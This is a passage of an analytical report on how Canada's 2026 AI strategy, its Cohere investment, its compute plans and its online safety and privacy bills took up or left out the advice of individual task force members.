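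Pichette wrote that American investors give their favourite companies more capital than they need, to show that those companies will outlast competitors, and then use their connections in Washington and big business to win them contracts. He wanted Canada to do the same. Serbinis also favoured champions, but he wanted a council that included business leaders to set the criteria for choosing a handful of them. Founders of the chosen companies would get Solomon's phone number and larger tax breaks, and the companies would get guaranteed contracts.

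Pichette's memorandum is poor evidence that Cohere in particular deserved the money, because he had an interest in the company, though his advice may still be right. The government should have stated that interest wherever it published his advice. BetaKit did so with the words "a Cohere investor" next to his name.

In the June strategy, ISED devoted a box to Cohere and LawZero as Canada's two organisations "at the frontier". In another, it praised a US$100 million venture fund that Inovia launched with the Mila institute in January 2026. Pineau of Cohere, Ramadori of LawZero and Pichette of Inovia were all on the task force. Canada has few such organisations, which made some overlap likely, but it doesn't help the government's claim to have taken balanced advice. The government also promised to keep Canadian foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Cohere's) anchored in the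 country and to help export them, but the strategy includes no sum or contract for Cohere.

On 29 October 2026, Carney committed the government to investing up to $1.6 billion in Cohere equity, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Some headlines left out the "up to". The government will pay in stages and require regular reports on Cohere's progress. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada. By 2030, it must also create at least 1,000 technical jobs in the country and spend at least $1.7 billion on additional computing there.

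Nvidia, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group are also investing. Cohere expects the whole round to reach as much as $7 billion, according to *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026). Carney said the government was investing on a "commercial basis", according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026), which also cites an earlier press report that the deal would value Cohere at US$20 billion. At that valuation, $1.6 billion would buy roughly 6% of the company.

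Cohere alone could therefore receive more than three times what the strategy set aside for the entire growth fund. Pichette had asked for contracts, but the government is buying shares instead, so taxpayers will share in Cohere's gains or losses. The government probably did not need Pichette to persuade it to support Cohere. It had already given the company a $240 million computing deal before the task force existed, and Solomon had said he would be "unapologetic about championing our champions".

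### How Canadian the computers should be

Members agreed that Canada could not expand its computing capacity alone. They disagreed about how much control to leave to foreign companies (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa must help speed up data centre build-out, AI advisors say*).

Bergen wanted computing and cloud services built "as Canadian as possible", under full Canadian legal control, with federal and provincial governments as the first big customers. One worry was foreign laws that let other governments demand information about Canadians. Rae proposed a law requiring any foreign cloud company that runs critical services to hand operational authority to a Canadian entity. He also wanted a federal fund to offer Canadian data centre companies cheap long-term capital.

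Ouimette replied that "a fully sovereign Canadian cloud is unattainable in the short or medium term" because Canada doesn't make enough of the parts. An AI data centre needs specialised chips, electrical and networking equipment, and software to train and manage models. Canadian firms make only some of these, and Canada has recently lost its leading contenders in chips.

Ouimette proposed a large cluster that the government would back with loan guarantees or long-term power purchases. Canadian firms would set up and power the cluster, and part of its capacity would go to Canadian companies and researchers. Foreign developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could rent much of the rest, which would help pay for it.

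Rae and Ouimette disagree less than this suggests. Rae also wanted "foreign capital and big tech" as major tenants of new computing campuses, but he would not accept foreign companies having the final say over critical services. Each man's advice fits his background, Rae's in Canadian cloud companies and Ouimette's at Amazon.

The government came closer to Ouimette's advice on supply and to Bergen's and Rae's on control. In the strategy, ISED estimates that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, and expects the large, mostly foreign cloud companies to supply much of it. The government also wants a sovereign alternative that operates under Canadian control and law. Its "build-partner-buy" approach leaves plenty of room for foreign equipment and partners. The strategy does not include the law Rae proposed.

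Prospective partners proposed the 850 megawatts by 2030 cited in the strategy, with room to grow to 2.3 gigawatts. The figure is not a government commitment, and negotiations were still going on in June. The full 850 megawatts would meet only about 15% of the estimated need.

Pichette wanted Canada to add far more electricity for AI, up to 250 terawatt-hours a year. By comparison, 850 megawatts running continuously would use about 7.4 terawatt-hours a year. Several members worried more about delays. Debow and Gibson wanted special zones with fast permits, and Rae thought pre-approved sites could cut the time to open a 100-megawatt data centre from five years to two.

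In the November budget the government proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) links the pledge to smaller start-ups that can't get enough computing. The 500 megawatts may be part of the 850 or additional to it, so the two figures can't safely be added.

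Three weeks later, Solomon gave Canadian suppliers a more direct advantage. The strategy had added $700 million to the Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing. The fund will now cover 80% of the cost if a company buys from a sovereign provider, according to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Nichols, 2026). This is close to what Bergen and Rae wanted, provided "sovereign" means Canadian-controlled. The government was still defining the term in February 2026.

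### Moonshots, researchers and skills

Agrawal thought AI policy should start with a result people care about, whereas most of it started with models and computers. Each of his five moonshots would have a single goal, such as cutting health care waits to one-tenth of their present length or sharply reducing the number of eight-year-olds who read poorly. He argued in *Canada Needs an AI 'Moonshot'* that companies wouldn't pursue such goals by themselves because the benefits would go to society at large. He thought the hardest part would be getting hospitals and other institutions to share data and change how they work, which they were unlikely to do without a compelling public goal.

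The health mission has $200 million in funding but so far no target for waiting times. The strategy also lists two health data projects at $100 million each, which may be the same $200 million listed twice. Agrawal wanted people to judge the strategy "not by how widely AI is deployed" but by measurable improvements in Canadians' lives. The government did nearly the reverse by making AI adoption one of its main targets. It wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

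Bowling's advice fared better. He called the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which fund leading researchers, an "AI talent factory", and the government promised to increase their number by about half. It also promised faster entry for skilled AI workers and an easier route to permanent residence. Bowling and Gupta had also wanted quicker or more flexible study permits for foreign students, but the strategy includes no action on those.

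Gutiw wanted the government to treat AI skills as "a national imperative". The resulting literacy initiative will offer basic training to everyone and aims to reach 1 million students entering post-secondary education and more than 3,000 teachers. The strategy gives no overall budget for it. The strategy also leaves out Laplante's proposed fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI, which would have provided bursaries and tax credits.

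Ryan wanted employers to train the workers they already have, including in communication and problem solving, which are hard to automate. The government promised to assess what mid-career training exists and to form "workforce alliances" that include unions. Its bigger commitment, up to 90,000 jobs and work placements, is mostly for young people starting out, so it does little to address Ryan's main concern.

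Naylor advised against creating new AI agencies and wanted a temporary group to study other countries' plans and write a better one for Canada. The government has since set up Digital Transformation Canada and two advisory councils despite his warning about adding more bodies, though a temporary group might have been just as slow.

Vinson asked for $5.2 billion to close the gap in internet access for First Nations by 2030, the most expensive request after Serbinis's. People can't use AI tools, or the free online training in them, without a decent connection. The strategy includes a general promise of more fibre and satellite links, but no sum or target for First Nations. Vinson also wanted Indigenous governments and organisations to get a share of the government's $2 billion computing programme. The closest measure is a preference for data centre bids with Indigenous participation, which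 Hemmadi reported before the strategy came out.

November's headlines about the budget covered tax breaks, computing and federal IT. It isn't clear from them whether the government also funded the extra research chairs, the health mission, the literacy initiative or First Nations connectivity. Readers can check the spending tables in Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) for these items, and for whether any of the money is new or comes from an earlier budget.

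## Advice on safety, public trust and security, and what became of it

The other seven members advised on safe AI and public trust, or on security. They mostly wanted rules, regulators and alliances, so two bills introduced later in June 2026 are at least as important a part of the government's answer to them as the strategy.

### Four reports on safety and trust

In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Owen advised the government to do without a general AI law for now and bring back two lapsed bills. One was the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63), which covered social media and which Owen wanted to extend to AI platforms. The other was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, from the same package as AIDA.

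A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the first law. It could demand data from companies, audit their algorithms and impose penalties. Companies would have to look for risks before and after releasing a product, protect children, and remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Owen wanted privacy law to provide for labels and watermarks on AI-generated content, a right to have personal data deleted, and human review of important automated decisions.

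Owen argued that voluntary ethics codes are not enough, because companies design AI around their commercial incentives and bear little legal responsibility for the harm it causes. He also argued that if people can't trust the technology, they need to be able to trust the institutions overseeing it. He cited polls in which only 32% of Canadians thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks and 85% wanted government oversight. But respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster they favour oversight, so the 85% is weak support for this particular commission.

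Adeyemi wanted to ban some uses of AI, including real-time biometric surveillance and systems that judge guilt, according to *Canada's AI task force is split* (Hemmadi, 2026). The European Union's AI Act has similar bans. Under Adeyemi's proposal, an "AI equity commission" would enforce Canada's bans. It would include legal, civil rights and technical experts, along with members of Black, Indigenous and other racialized communities. Adeyemi also proposed an audit of the government's own AI to find risky systems without safeguards and check their effects on equality.

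Wells also borrowed from the European law. The government would sort AI uses into tiers of risk and draw "red lines" around those too dangerous and too poorly understood to allow. A human would have to stay involved when AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, do critical work. Wells wanted an independent regulator, ombudsman or commissioner. According to BetaKit, this office would monitor the government's use of AI, a much narrower job than policing the industry.

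Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, thought Canada first needed a common understanding of what can go wrong. She proposed a "taxonomy of risks" focused on visible, measurable risks that cause material harm, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm or defaming someone. Departments would then apply existing law and write specific rules for the sectors they oversee, and a new unit would coordinate them. Pineau also wanted support for open-source AI, which others can inspect and adapt, to "break the monopoly of AI".

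Measurable harm is a sensible basis for a regulator's everyday work, but a poor one for preparing for accidents that haven't happened yet. Pineau's approach would probably also place fewer duties on Cohere than Owen's or Wells's. She did warn, however, that Canada would face a backlash and lose many of its AI investments if it failed to overcome public distrust.

### Security terms, allies and defence companies

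Shelly Bruce used to run the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. She wanted the government to set minimum security terms for companies that run large or widely used AI models. The companies would need cyber defences, independent assessments and a record of every component in their systems. They would also have to report serious incidents and "near-misses", which can reveal a weakness before it does any damage.

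Bruce also suggested labelling widely used AI a "system of importance", so that her former agency could give the companies running it advice and technical help. She wanted to add security to CAISI's responsibilities and proposed that Canada host the next big international meeting on AI safety and security.

Sam Ramadori proposed a coalition of "middle powers" that would pool money, computing and research as an alternative to depending on the United States or China. He also wanted a fund for AI with both civilian and military uses, modelled on In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for American intelligence agencies. The fund would be part of BOREALIS, a federal defence research body, and would help start-ups win national security contracts.

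James Neufeld wanted the government to name national champions in defence AI. He thought grants often tied up talented people in "zombie" companies that sell very little. He also worried that senior public servants leave government and then advance the interests of foreign firms. Neufeld's company sells crisis alerts, so he might benefit if the government chose security companies to support.

### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

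Owen listed disinformation, fake intimate images, impersonation, discrimination, manipulation and chatbots that mishandle mental health crises. The list does not include two of the gravest risks that AI researchers discuss: loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help make biological weapons.

BetaKit and Hemmadi don't mention these risks in their accounts of the other six members' advice either. Both accounts are selective, so the original reports may well discuss them. Wells's advice to keep critical agents under human control comes closest to addressing loss of control. Bruce's security terms would make it harder to steal or tamper with a powerful model, but wouldn't stop a customer from misusing it.

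Ramadori probably raised the subject. His organisation, LawZero, is developing AI that is safe by design and can oversee other companies' AI agents. ISED's first question on security, which was about "emerging security risks" and how to head off future threats, also gave him an opening to do so.

### Whether to pass new laws

Bergen argued that Canadian rules would come too late to influence the most advanced models and too early to address applications that don't exist yet. Bergen also said a long legislative process risked "introducing considerable legal uncertainty at a pivotal moment". Debow wanted Solomon to apply existing privacy and security laws and not revive AIDA, arguing that new regulations could "stifle AI adoption". If the government had to regulate, he wanted "clear and lightweight" rules, ready within six months.

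Their position had some basis in recent events. The bill containing AIDA had been before Parliament for two and a half years when it died (DLA Piper, 2026). Bergen is also right that Canada has little say over how foreign companies train their models. But it can set conditions for products sold to Canadians, and Owen and Adeyemi mostly proposed rules of that kind. The existing laws Debow pointed to also have gaps. When the Government of Canada (2026) proposed a new privacy law in June, it noted that the current one is more than 25 years old and predates deepfakes.

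Several members wanted something in between. Blais proposed a voluntary "Canadian AI trust label". To earn it, a generative tool would have to be secure, give reasons for its output and keep people in charge. Companies would apply to improve their reputation, but careless ones could choose not to. Wells and Covent wanted the government to favour suppliers that meet ethics and safety criteria, which would put more pressure on companies, at least those that want public contracts.

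Covent also proposed a national system to track and investigate AI failures, from self-driving car crashes to serious errors by automated services. Both sides should want this, since the records would help show whether existing laws are adequate.

Hemmadi describes a split between industry groups, which favoured light regulation, and academics, who wanted legislation now. That roughly fits Debow, Bergen and Owen, but Bruce, who came from the security services, wanted binding terms, and Covent, who came from business, wanted investigations. The two sides were also closer than Hemmadi's description suggests. Owen, like Debow, thought Canada could manage without a general AI law, at least at first. They disagreed about whether companies needed new duties under more specific laws.

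In its summary of the member reports, ISED included the trust labels, the risk tiers and incident reporting. It mentioned "oversight mechanisms" but not Owen's commission, and left out Adeyemi's bans.

### What went into the strategy

The next table compares 13 of the seven members' proposals with *AI for All*, using the same definitions as the earlier one.

| Member | Proposal | Closest action in the June 2026 strategy | Result |
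|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Online harms law covering AI, with a new commission | Promise of online safety laws | In part |
| Owen | Privacy law with labels on AI content and human review | New privacy law; work on watermarking | In part |
| Adeyemi | List of prohibited uses | None | Absent |
| Adeyemi | Audit of the government's own AI | None | Absent |
| Wells | Risk tiers with red lines | None | Absent |
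| Wells | Independent watchdog for government AI | None | Absent |
| Pineau | Common taxonomy of risks | CAISI to track emerging risks | In part |
| Pineau | Support for open-source AI | International funding effort and a shared library of tools | Adopted |
| Bruce | Minimum security terms for large models | Cooperation with leading AI companies on security threats | In part |
| Bruce | Security role for CAISI | More money for CAISI, no specific security role | In part |
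| Ramadori | Coalition of middle powers | Expansion of the Sovereign Technology Alliance | Adopted |
| Ramadori | Investment fund for dual-use AI | Priority for dual-use projects, no dedicated fund | In part |
| Neufeld | Named champions in defence AI | General support for Canadian champions | In part |

The four proposals missing from the strategy would all have restricted AI or put someone in charge of checking on it, and two concerned the government's own systems. ISED promised "human-in-the-loop" oversight of meaningful decisions in the public service, but the strategy's actions don't include an AI regulator or a list of banned uses.

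The government promised CAISI $50 million to track risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models openly. That matches the amount in the 2024 budget for setting up the institute, but is only about 2% of the strategy's $2.3 billion. The evaluations could help a future regulator, but CAISI, as the strategy describes it, has no power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

Blais's advice had more effect. The planned Canada Trusted AI Certification program, meant to help people identify trustworthy products, closely resembles the label he proposed. ISED also promised to renew funding for work on AI standards. It did less with Covent's proposed tracking system, mentioning reports of AI incidents as a useful signal of safety but committing to no action on them.

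The Sovereign Technology Alliance closely matches Ramadori's coalition. Canada and Germany launched it in February 2026 to share AI models, infrastructure, capital and research, and the government now wants to add more allies. The partners also plan common standards for evaluating AI, which could give Canada more influence over safety than it would have alone if enough countries with large markets join.

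The government also promised to support research on Canadian foundation models "built with safety at their core", without naming an amount. The strategy comes closest to discussing loss of control in ISED's box on LawZero, which describes the aim of keeping "increasingly capable AI" aligned with human interests. Elsewhere, ISED cites a finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but treats this finding mainly as a problem of low trust.

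### The online safety and privacy bills

On 10 June 2026, six days after the strategy came out, Culture Minister Marc Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and place a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. Companies would have to write safety plans, and the commission could fine them heavily. Blakes' *Canada's Digital Safety Act* notes that the bill revives several proposals from Bill C-63, including its seven categories of harmful content.

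Owen therefore got most of his main proposal. But he had advised the government on online harms before the task force existed, and C-63 already included the commission, so the idea for the commission can't have come from his memorandum. It's more plausible that he helped persuade the government to include chatbots.

Most of the argument since then has been about social media. The bill would ban accounts for children under 16, but a platform could get an exemption once the commission approved its safety plan. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, objected that the bill sets no criteria or timeline for exemptions and relies on a commission that doesn't exist yet. He quoted a Conservative MP, Jacob Mantle, who said the government expected the regulator to need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. Millions of people might have to prove their age in the meantime.

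Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary advised the House of Commons heritage committee to delay the ban until the commission could review the plans. Schuler reported on 24 November, in *OpenMedia to CHPC*, that the digital rights group OpenMedia had asked the committee to make the commission more independent and rethink the age checks. Owen also testified, and when Conservatives raised free speech, he asked whether he had "a Charter right to receive amplified information", referring to Canada's constitutional charter of rights.

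By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill had by then been before Parliament for almost six months, and Debow had set six months as the limit for finishing the rules. The Liberals have a majority, so the bill will probably pass, with whatever changes Miller accepts.

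Solomon introduced the privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June. It would let people have their personal data deleted, including deepfakes, and set higher standards for handling children's data, according to CFJC Today's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). Gowling WLG says it also covers automated decisions and allows fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The bill does not include a separate AI act, so Debow and Bergen got what they wanted on AIDA.

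The new regulator would take over enforcement of consumer privacy law from the Privacy Commissioner, according to The Wire Report's *Solomon touts regulator's unprecedented 'enforcement power' under privacy, social media bills* (2026). Owen had wanted the two bodies to share data and work together. Putting both laws under one regulator may avoid some duplication, but it gives a new organisation a lot to do at once.

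C-36 has moved more slowly. A July copy of Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026) shows no activity after the bill's introduction, and on 19 September Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that it was still waiting for the fall session. Parliament's page for the bill lists any later stages. If the bill passes, Geist expects it to take effect only around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

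### Following one proposal: chatbots and minors

Owen and Adeyemi both wanted to protect minors from harmful chatbots and pointed to a California law, Senate Bill 243. The law requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users to crisis services when needed. Owen proposed assessments of how products affect children, high-privacy default settings, and protocols for conversations with users in crisis. Adeyemi wanted chatbots to remind children that they are talking to an AI, because children might become emotionally dependent on AI companions.

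None of this appears in ISED's Summary of Inputs, which mentions neither chatbots nor the protection of minors, even though two of the four members on the safety theme had raised both. The Wire Report's headline about the public's concerns mentioned children, so the subject had come up in the public consultation too. Of the 3,146 respondents who gave their age group, only four were under 18.

In the strategy, ISED promised legal tools to "ensure that interactions with chatbots are safe", and online safety laws that would protect children, among others. It didn't mention crisis protocols, impact assessments or reminders. Neither the summary nor the strategy indicates that two members had proposed fairly specific rules.

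Bill C-34 restored some of the details. CKOM reported that it would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. The California provisions that Owen cited cover suicide and self-harm but not violence. The most likely reason for the addition is the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, which happened after the members had written their reports and which Miller cited when defending the bill in committee.

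The bill sets a minimum age for social media accounts but not for chatbots. Miller explained that chatbots can do children a lot of damage but can also be useful in education and in the AI strategy. This approach is consistent with Owen's and Adeyemi's advice, since both asked for safer design. Readers can check the bill's text and the coming amendments to see whether children will also get Adeyemi's reminders.

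The protocols will need a regulator to enforce them. If Parliament passes the bill in early 2027 and the commission takes the 12 to 18 months that Mantle cited, enforcement would begin in 2028, more than two years after Owen and Adeyemi submitted their advice.
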